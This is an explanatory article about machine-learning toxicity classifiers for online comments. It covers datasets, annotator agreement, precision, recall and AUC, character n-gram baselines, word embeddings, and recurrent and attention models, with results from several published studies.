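# Neural and pretrained language-model classifiers for toxic content, from LSTMs to fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa

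## What a toxicity classifier does and how its performance is measured

A toxicity classifier is a program that estimates whether a piece of writing, usually an online comment or a social media post, is abusive. News sites, forums and social networks use classifiers to remove abusive posts or pass them to human moderators, and researchers use them to count abuse in collections too large for anyone to read. Nearly all of them learn from examples that people have labelled by hand. A learning algorithm fits a model to the labels on thousands of comments, and the model can then score comments nobody has labelled. Between about 2015 and 2026, the models changed from ones based on counts of letter sequences to recurrent neural networks, and then to large pretrained models such as BERT and RoBERTa. The task, the main datasets and the measures of success changed much less, and many disagreements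 about how good the models are arise from these.

### From text to score to label

A classifier is a function *f* that maps a text *x* to a score between 0 and 1. The text gets the label "toxic" if *f(x)* is above a threshold *t* and "not toxic" otherwise. In some datasets, several labels can apply at once (an insult can also be a threat), so the model outputs one score per label, each with its own threshold. If the labels are mutually exclusive, the scores sum to one and the model picks the label with the highest score, so no threshold is necessary.

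The meaning of a classifier's score depends on its training target. In *Ex Machina*, a study of personal attacks on Wikipedia's discussion pages, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2017) trained the same models on two targets. The first was the majority verdict of the people who labelled a comment, so the score estimates the probability that most annotators would call it an attack. The second was the share of annotators who saw an attack, and the score estimates that share. Neither score measures severity. Noever (2018), in *Machine Learning Suites for Online Toxicity Detection*, illustrated this with an apology in which a Twitter chief executive admitted that the company "sucked" at handling trolls, which a public scoring service rated 0.77.

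The right threshold depends on how the classifier will be used. Wulczyn and colleagues wanted to estimate how common attacks were, so they chose the threshold at which false alarms and misses were equal in number, 0.425. At that setting, 37% of the comments the model flagged were not attacks according to the human labels, and the model missed 37% of the real attacks, so the total it flagged was about right. A moderator who deletes whatever the model flags would want a quite different threshold. In *Deep Learning for User Comment Moderation*, Pavlopoulos, Malakasiotis and Androutsopoulos (2017) worked with Gazzetta, a Greek sports portal, and used two thresholds. The system rejects comments above the upper one, accepts comments below the lower one, and sends those in between to a person. Moderators were confused when asked to set the thresholds themselves, so the researchers asked what share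 of comments they could check by hand and calculated the thresholds from that.

### Toxic, hateful, offensive, abusive

Researchers have used at least four names for what these programs look for, and the names overlap without being synonyms.

*Toxicity* is the term used by Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools against online abuse. *Challenges for Toxic Comment Classification* (van Aken, Risch and colleagues, 2018) reports that Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. This definition was later disputed. The comment "Did you even read the article, or do you just enjoy hearing yourself type?" would probably qualify, although it contains no swear word and names no group.

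In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) define *hate speech* as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group or aims to derogate, humiliate or insult its members. A mild example is "Women are too dim to edit an encyclopedia."

*Offensive language* is a wider category. *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019) defines it to include any profanity and any insult or threat, open or veiled. "This bloody printer is a piece of crap" is offensive in this sense, even though it is about a printer and not a person.

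*Abusive language* usually implies an intent to hurt someone. *Finding Good Representations of Emotions for Text Classification* (2018), following earlier work on Twitter, defines it as strongly impolite, rude or hurtful language that uses profanity. Yin and Zubiaga (2021), in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, add that intention is a strong component. "You're a damn liar and you know it" fits both descriptions. Yin and Zubiaga treat hate speech as a subset of both offensive and abusive language, and a personal attack as one aimed at an individual for any reason. Researchers also use "abusive language" loosely for everything these classifiers try to detect.

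Each dataset defines its categories differently. *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (Waseem and Hovy, 2016) lists eleven grounds for marking a tweet, including slurs, negative stereotypes of a minority, the defence of xenophobia and support for hashtags such as #BanIslam. A polite tweet can meet several of these. Davidson and colleagues, by contrast, criticised earlier work for confusing hate speech with offensive language, and told their annotators that an offensive word does not by itself make something hate speech. *Define Your Terms* (2024) compares several definitions, including one that excludes blasphemy and defamation from hate speech and another that depends only on whether a post could offend anyone. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of datasets in African languages, groups swearing and name-calling under "abuse" and keeps hate separate. *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?* (Fortuna,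 Soler and Wanner, 2020) compared categories across datasets and found that few people had tried to clarify them. So when a model trained on one dataset does badly on another, part of the drop in performance may come from the change of definition rather than a weakness in the model.

### Five datasets

Much of the research uses five English datasets. Three come from Twitter and two from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. The last of the Twitter sets is OLID, the Offensive Language Identification Dataset, which Zampieri and colleagues built for a 2019 research competition. The largest dataset is the one Jigsaw published for a machine learning competition on the website Kaggle. The percentages for the Jigsaw and Davidson sets are calculated from counts by van Aken and colleagues.

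| Dataset | Source | Labels | Size | Class balance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waseem and Hovy | Twitter | racism, sexism, neither | 16,914 | 11.7% racism, 20.0% sexism |
| Davidson and colleagues | Twitter | hate speech, offensive, neither | about 24,800 | 5.8% hate speech, 77.4% offensive |
| Wulczyn and colleagues | Wikipedia | personal attack or not | 115,737 | 11.7% attacks |
| Jigsaw Kaggle set (2018) | Wikipedia | toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult, identity hate (can overlap) | 223,549 | 9.6% toxic, 0.3% threat |
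| OLID | Twitter | offensive or not, then type and target | 14,100 | 32.9% offensive |

All of these balances are artificial. Abuse is rare enough that a random sample would contain very little of it, so each team searched for it. Waseem and Hovy searched for slurs and for terms that attract abuse, such as the hashtag of the Australian cooking show *My Kitchen Rules*, and all 1,972 of their racist tweets came from nine accounts. Davidson and colleagues searched for words in Hatebase, an online lexicon of hate terms, but most annotators judged only about one tweet in twenty to be hate speech. Zampieri and colleagues dropped search terms that returned too few offensive tweets (5.9% for "they are") and drew half their tweets from political keywords to keep the offensive share near 30%.

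The effect is large in the Wikipedia data. Wulczyn and colleagues drew 37,611 comments at random and found that 0.9% were attacks. They added 78,126 comments written by users around the time Wikipedia blocked them for personal attacks, of which 16.9% were attacks. The 11.7% in the table is the share in the two samples combined.

Twitter datasets can also shrink over time. Waseem and Hovy released tweet identifiers rather than texts, so later researchers had to download the tweets again. *Neural Character-based Composition Models for Abuse Detection* (2018) reports retrieving 16,202 of the 16,907 tweets, while *Neural Word Decomposition Models for Abusive Language Detection* (2019) reports only 11,170, of which 17 were racist. Two results on the Waseem and Hovy dataset may therefore come from rather different data. OLID has lasted better because it does not depend on identifiers, and *Offensive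 Language Detection on Social Media Using XLNet* (2025) still uses it as its benchmark.

### Who decides what is toxic

Most of the labels come from crowd-workers, who do small paid tasks through an online platform. Wulczyn and colleagues used one of the more careful procedures. Each worker first had to pass a ten-question test, and about one in ten of the questions they then answered was also a test. The researchers removed anyone whose accuracy on these fell below 70%. They asked whether each comment contained a personal attack or harassment, using the wording that had produced the most agreement in a trial. At least ten people judged each comment, and the majority answer became its label.

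Other teams collected fewer labels per item. Davidson and colleagues had three or more per tweet. Hate speech was the majority label for 5% of the tweets and the unanimous label for only 1.3%. For OLID, two people labelled each tweet, and a third joined when they disagreed on any of the three levels, which happened about 40% of the time. Waseem and Hovy labelled their tweets themselves and asked an outside reviewer to check the labels. Most of the disagreements concerned sexism. For example, they had marked "There just horrible #lemontarts #MKR" as sexist, and the reviewer had not.

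The usual way to report agreement is a coefficient that allows for luck. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines his as

α = 1 − D<sub>o</sub> / D<sub>e</sub>

where D<sub>o</sub> is the disagreement observed and D<sub>e</sub> the disagreement to expect if the labels had nothing to do with the items. Perfect agreement gives 1 and pure chance gives 0. In his small example two observers judge ten items as 0 or 1 and agree on six. That sounds passable. But 14 of their 20 answers are 0, so two answers drawn at random would differ only about 44% of the time, and the observers differed 40% of the time. Alpha is 1 − 0.40/0.44, or roughly 0.1.

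Wulczyn and colleagues report an alpha of 0.45, meaning their annotators disagreed a little more than half as often as expected by chance. That is low for content analysis, the field the measure comes from, where researchers commonly want at least 0.8 and discard data below 0.667. Annotators can still agree on most comments when alpha is this low. On a set of Gazzetta comments with almost the same alpha (0.476), Pavlopoulos and colleagues found that any two annotators agreed 81% of the time. Alpha was much lower than 0.81 because it corrects for chance agreement, which was high: 78% of the comments were acceptable, so two people answering at random in the same proportions would have agreed about two-thirds of the time.

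An alpha of 0.45 thus indicates that one annotator's label on a borderline comment is weak evidence of how another would label it, though ten annotators' pooled labels are much more stable. It also suggests that some comments have no correct label, only a split of opinion, and a model that disagrees with the assigned label on those comments is not clearly wrong.

### Precision, recall, F1 and ROC-AUC

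Suppose that a site receives 10,000 comments, of which 1,000 are toxic. A classifier catches 870 of them and also flags 306 harmless comments. (These rates match the average precision and recall that van Aken and colleagues measured for their best single neural network on the Jigsaw data.) There are then 870 true positives (TP), 306 false positives (FP), 130 false negatives (FN) and 8,694 true negatives (TN), and the standard measures follow:

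- Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 870 / 1,176 = 0.74, the share of flagged comments that are toxic.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 870 / 1,000 = 0.87, the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.80, the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either of them is low.

Accuracy, the share of all comments labelled correctly, is 96% here, but it is nearly useless as a measure of performance. Noever points out that a program that labelled every comment in the Jigsaw data benign would be right about 90% of the time.

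F1 describes one class, and there are two common ways to combine several. Macro-F1 computes F1 for each class separately and takes the plain average, so a class with 100 comments counts as much as one with 10,000:

macro-F1 = (F1<sub>1</sub> + … + F1<sub>K</sub>) / K, for K classes.

Micro-F1 first adds up the counts over all classes and then computes a single value:

micro-F1 = 2ΣTP / (2ΣTP + ΣFP + ΣFN).

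When each text has exactly one label and the sums run over every class, micro-F1 equals accuracy. In the example above, F1 is 0.80 for the toxic class and 0.98 for the harmless one. A paper could therefore report the same predictions as 0.80 (toxic class), 0.89 (macro) or 0.96 (micro), so a reader comparing two papers has to check which F1 each one reports.

The choice of average can hide poor performance on a small class. The classifier of Davidson and colleagues had an overall F1 of 0.90, but on hate speech, the class the study was about, its precision was 0.44 and its recall 0.61, for an F1 of about 0.51. The overall score was high because the large offensive class dominated the average. Macro-F1 guards against this by weighting all classes equally. On OLID's test set, labelling every tweet inoffensive gives 72% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.42.

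All of these numbers depend on the threshold. ROC-AUC does not. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), as the threshold moves from 1 down to 0, and AUC is the area under that curve. It has a simpler reading as the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one:

AUC = (number of toxic–harmless pairs in the right order + ½ × ties) / (number of pairs).

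If two toxic comments score 0.9 and 0.4 and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the toxic comment scores higher in five of the six possible toxic-harmless pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5 on average.

AUC is calculated from rates within each class, so it does not change when toxic comments become rarer, but precision falls sharply. The classifier in the example has a recall of 0.87 and a false-positive rate of 306/9,000, or 3.4%. If only 1% of the comments were toxic, about the rate in the random sample from Wikipedia, its precision would be about 21%.

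| | 10% toxic | 1% toxic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic comments | 1,000 | 100 |
| Caught | 870 | 87 |
| False alarms | 306 | 337 |
| Precision | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Recall | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

Four out of five flagged comments are now harmless, though the classifier is exactly as good as before at telling the two kinds apart. In general, if π is the share of toxic comments, r the recall and f the false-positive rate,

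precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

To get back to a precision of 0.74 without losing recall, the site would need a false-positive rate of about 0.3%, an eleventh of its current rate. The classifier of Wulczyn and colleagues reached 0.34% on randomly drawn comments, but at that threshold it caught only 63% of the attacks. Assuming constant error rates may be somewhat pessimistic, because harmless comments written during a quarrel are probably harder to recognize as harmless than everyday ones, so the false-positive rate could fall on ordinary traffic. Even so, a precision or F1 score from any of the five datasets holds only for that dataset's mixture of comments.

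### The baseline: counting letters

Before neural networks took over, the standard method was logistic regression on character n-grams, and it was the one they had to beat. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive characters or words. The program cuts a comment into all its runs of, say, one to five characters and counts them. It has learned a weight for each run, positive if the run is typical of abuse and negative if it is typical of harmless text. It multiplies counts by weights, adds everything up, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

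*f(x)* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), where z = b + w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + …

Here x<sub>j</sub> is the count of the j-th n-gram, often rescaled, w<sub>j</sub> is its weight, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the cross-entropy, −[y log *f(x)* + (1 − y) log(1 − *f(x)*)], over the labelled comments, where y is 1 for abuse and 0 otherwise. y can also be a fraction, such as 0.7 if seven out of ten annotators saw an attack. Wulczyn and colleagues found that these fractional targets helped a little even at predicting the majority verdict.

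Character n-grams handle misspellings better than whole-word counts do. A word-based model gives "idiooot" no weight unless that spelling occurred in training. Split into three-letter sequences, "idiot" gives *idi*, *dio* and *iot*, and "idiooot" still contains the first two, so most of the evidence remains. The method can still miss some misspellings, such as "id1ot", which shares no three-letter sequence with "idiot", only the pairs *id* and *ot*. Abusive writers misspell often, sometimes to get past filters. On their tweets, Waseem and Hovy measured an F1 of 73.9 with character n-grams and 64.6 with words, and character n-grams also did better in most of Wulczyn and colleagues' comparisons.

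The model's weights can be inspected, and they show that it had learned what abusive people in that sample talked about as well as how they talked. The runs of letters that Waseem and Hovy found most indicative of racism included *isla* and *slam*, and those for sexism included *kat*, apparently from the name of a contestant on the cooking show. The model also can't use word order beyond a few letters, so it has no good way to tell who is insulting whom.

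It still came close to neural networks on the Jigsaw data, where van Aken and colleagues measured a macro-F1 of 0.776 for it and 0.783 for their best single neural network. Wulczyn and colleagues compared it with human annotators. They took 8,000 comments with twenty labels each and treated the majority of ten labels as the truth for each comment. They then pooled between one and ten of the remaining labels into a prediction and scored it in the same way as the classifier's. A single annotator reached an AUC of 88.5 (on a scale to 100), three together 95.5, five 97.1 and ten 98.5. The classifier reached 97.2. On a second measure, how well the scores rank comments by the share of annotators who saw an attack, the classifier scored between three annotators and five, which is the basis for the claim that it was as good as three.

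That claim is fair but narrow. AUC puts small groups of annotators at a slight disadvantage, because one annotator can only answer yes or no and three can produce only four different scores, which leaves many ties, while the classifier's scores vary continuously. The labels treated as correct also came from the same pool of 4,053 crowd-workers, about whom the researchers knew little. The classifier therefore matched a small panel's ability to predict the judgments of a larger panel of the same kind, and Wulczyn and colleagues warned that Wikipedia's editors might see personal attacks differently.

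## Word embeddings and recurrent networks, 2015 to 2018

Logistic regression on character n-grams learns a separate weight for each run of letters, and only from labelled comments. If "moron" is common in the training set and "imbecile" never appears, the model has no basis for scoring the second word as about as rude as the first, because the words share only one letter. Word embeddings address this gap by giving each word a vector, or list of numbers, learned from large amounts of unlabelled text, so that words used in similar ways get similar vectors. Recurrent networks then process these vectors in order, so word order can affect the score. The measured gains were mostly small, and embeddings accounted for a good part of them.

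### Comment embeddings against character n-grams

According to the survey *Tackling Online Abuse* (2019), the first neural method for detecting abuse came from Djuric, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Hate Speech Detection with Comment Embeddings*. They worked at Yahoo and used 951,736 comments from its finance site, 5.9% of them labeled "hate speech". They first used an existing algorithm, paragraph2vec, which needs no labels, to give every word and every comment a vector of 200 numbers. At each position in a comment, the algorithm averages the comment's vector with those of the five words on either side, uses the average to predict the middle word, and adjusts all the vectors to improve the prediction. They then used each comment's vector, instead of n-gram counts, as the input to logistic regression.

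The vectors captured useful similarities between words; the nearest neighbours of "fck" included its other spellings, related swear words and the less obvious "chit". But the method classified text only slightly better than plain word counts, with an AUC of 0.80 against 0.79. Djuric and colleagues did not compare it with character n-grams, and they stripped special characters beforehand, which would turn "a$$hole" into "ahole".

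A year later, another Yahoo team made the missing comparison on the same comments. In *Abusive Language Detection in Online User Content*, Nobata, Tetreault and colleagues (2016) trained one regression model on many kinds of features, first separately and then together.

| Features | AUC | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comment embeddings (Djuric and colleagues) | 0.801 | not reported |
| Average of word vectors trained on news | 0.785 | 0.631 |
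| Average of word vectors trained on Yahoo comments | 0.841 | 0.671 |
| Comment embeddings (Nobata and colleagues) | 0.852 | 0.672 |
| Words and word pairs | 0.853 | 0.741 |
| Character n-grams | 0.904 | 0.774 |
| All features, including grammar and word lists | 0.906 | 0.783 |

Character n-grams alone beat the embeddings by a wide margin, and adding all the other features increased their AUC by almost nothing. This comparison somewhat understates the value of the other features. On two further sets of Yahoo comments, adding them raised F1 from 0.726 to 0.795 (finance) and from 0.769 to 0.817 (news). The two teams' comment embeddings rest on the same idea but differ by 0.05 in AUC, so how one trains an embedding evidently matters a lot.

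An early recurrent network did no better. In *Do Characters Abuse More Than Words?*, Mehdad and Tetreault (2016) trained one recurrent language model on abusive comments and another on clean ones, then classified each new comment by which model gave it the higher probability. The character-based version had an AUC of 85 out of 100. A support vector machine, another simple linear classifier, reached 92 with character n-grams, and a combination of methods reached 93. The character features did best on disguised words, so Mehdad and Tetreault expected a smaller advantage in communities with little moderation, where writers have less reason to disguise anything.

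Researchers still use the two-step method of embedding text and then training a separate classifier, now with better embeddings. *Comparison of Modern Multilingual Text Embedding Techniques for Hate Speech Detection Task* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.887 on Lithuanian hate speech for a classifier trained on embeddings from the best of several recent models.

### How word2vec, GloVe and fastText learn their vectors

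The three best-known kinds of word embedding all rely on the tendency of related words to appear in similar contexts. For example, "moron" and "imbecile" both tend to follow "you absolute".

*word2vec* learns by prediction. In the version that Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, describe, known as skip-gram, the algorithm moves through a text and tries to predict the neighbours of each word. Every word *w* has two vectors, v<sub>w</sub> for when it is the centre word and v′<sub>w</sub> for when it is a neighbour. Computing a probability for every word in the vocabulary would be very slow, so the algorithm solves an easier problem. It takes a centre word *w*, a real neighbour *c* and *k* randomly drawn words n<sub>1</sub>, …, n<sub>k</sub>, and adjusts the vectors to increase

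log σ(v′<sub>c</sub> · v<sub>w</sub>) + Σ<sub>i</sub> log σ(−v′<sub>n<sub>i</sub></sub> · v<sub>w</sub>)

where σ is the squeezing function of logistic regression and the dot stands for the product of two vectors, which is large when they point the same way. The first term pulls the vectors of real neighbours together, and the second pushes random pairs apart. "Moron" and "imbecile" get similar vectors because they have to predict similar neighbours. The vectors also support a kind of arithmetic: "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" lands nearest to "Paris".

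*GloVe* starts from counts. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, first tabulate X<sub>ij</sub>, the number of times word *j* occurs near word *i* in the whole collection. They argue that ratios of these frequencies carry meaning. In their data "solid" is 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", "gas" is about a twelfth as likely, and for "water" the ratio is close to one. Vectors whose products match the logarithms of the counts preserve such ratios as differences between vectors, so the algorithm minimizes

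J = Σ<sub>i,j</sub> f(X<sub>ij</sub>) (w<sub>i</sub> · w̃<sub>j</sub> + b<sub>i</sub> + b̃<sub>j</sub> − log X<sub>ij</sub>)²

The vectors w and w̃ are again separate vectors for a word and a neighbour, and the b terms are constants for each word. The weight f(x) is (x/100)<sup>3/4</sup> for counts below 100 and 1 otherwise, so rare, unreliable pairs have little influence.

Neither method produces a vector for a spelling missing from its vocabulary. *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information* (Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues, 2016) describes *fastText*, a method developed at Facebook that solves this by building each word's vector from pieces of the word. It keeps skip-gram's training, but marks the beginning and end of each word with angle brackets, takes every run of three to six characters, and gives each run a vector. The word's vector is the sum of these vectors and a separate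 vector for the whole word. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses the example "where", whose three-character pieces are *&lt;wh*, *whe*, *her*, *ere* and *re&gt;*.

fastText can build a vector for an unseen word by adding up the vectors of its pieces. "Idiot" has 14 pieces of three to six characters, counting the marks *&lt;* and *&gt;* at the word's start and end, and the misspelling "idiooot" contains 7 of them, including *idio*. Its vector should therefore point roughly in the same direction as that of "idiot", even if the misspelling never appears in the training text. "Id1ot" shares only *&lt;id* and *ot&gt;* with the original, and many harmless words contain those too. Like the character n-gram baseline, fastText therefore handles misspellings that keep many of a word's pieces better than those that keep few, but it can also learn from unlabelled text.

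In English, the benefit is mostly for unusual words. Bojanowski and colleagues compared the similarity of word vectors with people's judgments of word similarity. The correlation rose from 0.43 to 0.47 on a test of rare English words and slipped from 0.72 to 0.71 on a test of common ones. The rare-word result is probably more relevant here because abusive comments are full of unusual spellings.

All three methods give a word the same vector in every sentence. "Pig" has one vector whether it appears in a post about farming or in an insult, so the classifier has to distinguish the two uses.

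### A recurrent classifier, step by step

Averaging the vectors of a comment's words discards their order. A recurrent network keeps track of word order by updating a memory after each word. Pavlopoulos and colleagues used a type called a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014) introduced for machine translation.

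The program first splits the comment into words and looks up each word's embedding, which here is a vector of 300 numbers. The embedding of the *t*-th word is x<sub>t</sub>. Every word missing from the vocabulary gets the same "unknown" vector.

The memory after word *t* is h<sub>t</sub>, a list of 128 numbers. To get from h<sub>t−1</sub> to h<sub>t</sub> the network computes

r<sub>t</sub> = σ(W<sub>r</sub>x<sub>t</sub> + U<sub>r</sub>h<sub>t−1</sub> + b<sub>r</sub>)

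z<sub>t</sub> = σ(W<sub>z</sub>x<sub>t</sub> + U<sub>z</sub>h<sub>t−1</sub> + b<sub>z</sub>)

h̃<sub>t</sub> = tanh(W<sub>h</sub>x<sub>t</sub> + U<sub>h</sub>(r<sub>t</sub> ⊙ h<sub>t−1</sub>) + b<sub>h</sub>)

h<sub>t</sub> = (1 − z<sub>t</sub>) ⊙ h<sub>t−1</sub> + z<sub>t</sub> ⊙ h̃<sub>t</sub>

The W's and U's are tables of learned weights, the b's are learned constants, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The *reset gate* r<sub>t</sub> holds numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how much of the old memory goes into a proposed new one, h̃<sub>t</sub>. The *update gate* z<sub>t</sub> determines how far the memory moves towards the proposal. If one entry of the memory is 0.2 and its proposed value is 0.9, an update gate of 0.1 changes the entry only slightly, to 0.27, while a gate of 0.9 changes it to 0.83. Both gates depend on the current word and the memory so far, so "stupid" can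 have a different effect after "you are" than after "I feel".

After the last word, *k*, a logistic layer turns the memory into a probability:

P(reject | comment) = σ(W<sub>p</sub>h<sub>k</sub> + b<sub>p</sub>)

This is logistic regression, as in the baseline, with the same cross-entropy loss, but its inputs are 128 numbers the network has computed instead of counts of letters. During training, an algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. At these sizes, the GRU has about 165,000 weights. Training also adjusts the embeddings, so a vector learned from general text can become more useful for detecting abuse.

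The older LSTM (long short-term memory), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed in 1997, keeps two lists. One is a memory cell c<sub>t</sub>, and the other is the output h<sub>t</sub> that the rest of the network uses. As *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (2014) explains, a *forget gate* f<sub>t</sub> scales down the old cell, an *input gate* i<sub>t</sub> scales the new content c̃<sub>t</sub>, and an *output gate* o<sub>t</sub> controls how much of the cell to pass on:

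c<sub>t</sub> = f<sub>t</sub> ⊙ c<sub>t−1</sub> + i<sub>t</sub> ⊙ c̃<sub>t</sub>, h<sub>t</sub> = o<sub>t</sub> ⊙ tanh(c<sub>t</sub>)

A GRU that keeps more of its old memory takes in less of the new word, because the two shares sum to one. An LSTM can vary the two shares independently, which requires about a third more weights for the same memory size. In practice the two networks perform about equally well, according to *One Model to Rule them all* (2017), a thesis on language processing.

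Both LSTMs and GRUs can lose information from the beginning of a long comment. If a GRU's update gate stays at 0.1, only 0.5% of an early entry in its memory remains after 50 more words, while at 0.01 about 60% remains. The network can learn to keep the gate low, but it has to do so at every irrelevant word. One remedy is a bidirectional network, which runs a second GRU or LSTM from the last word to the first and combines the two results.

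### Attention and convolution

Another remedy is to stop relying on the final memory. An attention layer lets the classifier draw on the memory after every word, with learned weights. In the version of Pavlopoulos and colleagues, a small network turns each h<sub>t</sub> into a single number e<sub>t</sub>, and then

a<sub>t</sub> = exp(e<sub>t</sub>) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(e<sub>j</sub>), h<sub>sum</sub> = Σ<sub>t</sub> a<sub>t</sub>h<sub>t</sub>

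The weights a<sub>t</sub> are positive and sum to one. If the three words of a comment get 0, 0 and 3, their weights are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.91 (rounded), so the third almost alone decides the outcome. The logistic layer takes h<sub>sum</sub> in place of h<sub>k</sub>. (The self-attention in BERT differs from this in relating all the words of a text to one another.)

Attention should help most when a long comment contains one abusive phrase. In *Detecting Online Hate Speech Using Context Aware Models*, Gao and Huang (2017) labelled 1,528 comments from ten Fox News discussions, about one in nine of them longer than 50 words, and trained a bidirectional LSTM on them. Adding attention raised the model's AUC from 0.682 to 0.735, and they suspected the gain came from comments in which hateful phrases were surrounded by neutral text.

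A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides a set of small detectors along the comment, without keeping a memory of earlier words. Each detector scores every run of, say, three consecutive word vectors, and the network keeps only the detector's highest score. Pavlopoulos and colleagues used 300 detectors for each length from one to four words on the Wikipedia data, which gives the logistic layer 1,200 numbers. A detector works much like a word n-gram feature that ignores where in the comment the run occurs, except that a run of similar words can also trigger it.

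### Greek sports fans and Wikipedia editors

Pavlopoulos and colleagues compared these designs on about 1.6 million comments from the Gazzetta portal, roughly a third of which moderators had rejected. They also used two Wikipedia datasets from Wulczyn and colleagues, the personal attacks set and a larger set of 159,686 comments labelled for toxicity. They ran Wulczyn and colleagues' software as the baseline, and tuning selected logistic regression on character n-grams for every dataset. The table gives AUC on a scale of 0 to 100.

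| Model | Wikipedia attacks | Wikipedia toxicity | Gazzetta, 100,000 training comments | Gazzetta, 1.45 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Character n-grams | 96.71 | 97.13 | 72.06 | not run |
| Plain average of word vectors | 92.81 | 94.61 | 73.82 | 76.85 |
| Attention-weighted average of word vectors | 97.06 | 97.94 | 74.96 | 78.64 |
| CNN | 97.07 | 97.86 | 71.34 | 77.35 |
| GRU | 97.71 | 98.42 | 75.10 | 79.41 |
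| GRU with attention | 97.68 | 98.38 | 76.15 | 79.58 |

AUC is the share of toxic–harmless pairs that a classifier puts in the right order. On Wikipedia toxicity, it rose from 97.13 to 98.42, so the share of pairs in the wrong order fell by 45%, from 2.87% to 1.58%. On Gazzetta, with the smaller training set, that share fell by only 15%, from 27.94% to 23.85%, although the gain in AUC was three times as large.

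Recurrence accounts for only part of this gain. The model in the third row of the table has no recurrent network. It averages the word vectors, weighting each by a score that depends on that word alone, so it ignores word order. It still beat character n-grams on every dataset, and it achieved about 60% of the total gain on Wikipedia toxicity and 70% on Gazzetta with the smaller training set. On personal attacks it achieved about a third, so word order may matter more there, perhaps because an attack depends on whom the insult is aimed at. The unweighted average did far worse on Wikipedia, probably because one insult has little effect on the average of a long comment.

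Adding attention to the GRU made less difference. It helped by a full point on Gazzetta with 100,000 training comments, by 0.17 with the full Gazzetta training set, and not at all on Wikipedia. The 0.17 gain is about what chance could produce. In a follow-up, *Improved Abusive Comment Moderation with User Embeddings*, Pavlopoulos, Malakasiotis and colleagues (2017) trained the plain GRU three more times and got an average of 79.24 on the same test comments, 0.17 below the first paper's 79.41.

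More data and better labels improved results about as much as a better model did. Training the GRU with attention on fourteen times as many comments raised its AUC from 76.15 to 79.58, nearly as large a gain as moving from n-grams to that network. The labels were inconsistent because Gazzetta's moderators were sometimes told to be stricter, for example during violent events. When five people relabelled 1,500 of the test comments under normal rules, the same trained network's AUC on those comments rose from 79.67 to 84.69. Some of the network's apparent errors were therefore due to temporary changes in moderation policy.

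### Sending the uncertain comments to a person

An AUC near 80 is too low for a system to work alone, which is why Pavlopoulos and colleagues wanted a person to check the comments between two thresholds. The portal specifies the *coverage*, the share of comments that the system should handle by itself. The program then sorts a set of already labelled comments by score and tries every possible lower threshold. For each, it sets the upper threshold so that the right share falls in between. It keeps the pair that maximizes

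F<sub>β</sub> = (1 + β²) P<sub>reject</sub> P<sub>accept</sub> / (β² P<sub>reject</sub> + P<sub>accept</sub>)

where P<sub>reject</sub> is the share of automatic rejections that are correct and P<sub>accept</sub> the share of automatic acceptances that are correct. They set β to 2, which puts more weight on P<sub>accept</sub>, because moderators worried more about letting abuse through than about blocking a harmless comment.

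On Gazzetta, when the system decided half the comments and moderators decided the rest (50% coverage), P<sub>accept</sub> and P<sub>reject</sub> were both at least 0.85. With no moderators, P<sub>accept</sub> was still at least 0.82, but P<sub>reject</sub> could be as low as 0.56, so more than four in ten of the comments the system deleted might have been acceptable. Giving half the comments to moderators therefore mainly protects users who post harmless comments. On Wikipedia, both shares were at least 0.94 at any coverage. But about 90% of the toxicity set is harmless and neither share measures recall, so a system could in principle reach 0.94 on both while accepting 60% of the toxic comments.

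### The Kaggle data and its errors

Jigsaw released its six-label Wikipedia dataset in December 2017 for the Toxic Comment Classification Challenge on Kaggle. Van Aken and colleagues compared ten neural networks with logistic regression on this dataset and, separately, on the tweet dataset of Davidson and colleagues. They also combined the predictions of all the models in an ensemble, using decision trees to learn which models to rely on for each kind of comment. The table lists selected results as macro-F1 scores.

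| Model | Wikipedia F1 | Wikipedia AUC | Twitter F1 | Twitter AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression, words | 0.747 | 0.962 | 0.746 | 0.933 |
| Logistic regression, characters | 0.776 | 0.975 | 0.764 | 0.937 |
| CNN, fastText | 0.776 | 0.981 | 0.775 | 0.948 |
| LSTM, GloVe | 0.777 | 0.980 | 0.781 | 0.953 |
| Bidirectional GRU, GloVe | 0.772 | 0.981 | 0.784 | 0.955 |
| Bidirectional GRU with attention, fastText | 0.783 | 0.983 | 0.791 | 0.958 |
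| Ensemble | 0.791 | 0.983 | 0.793 | 0.953 |

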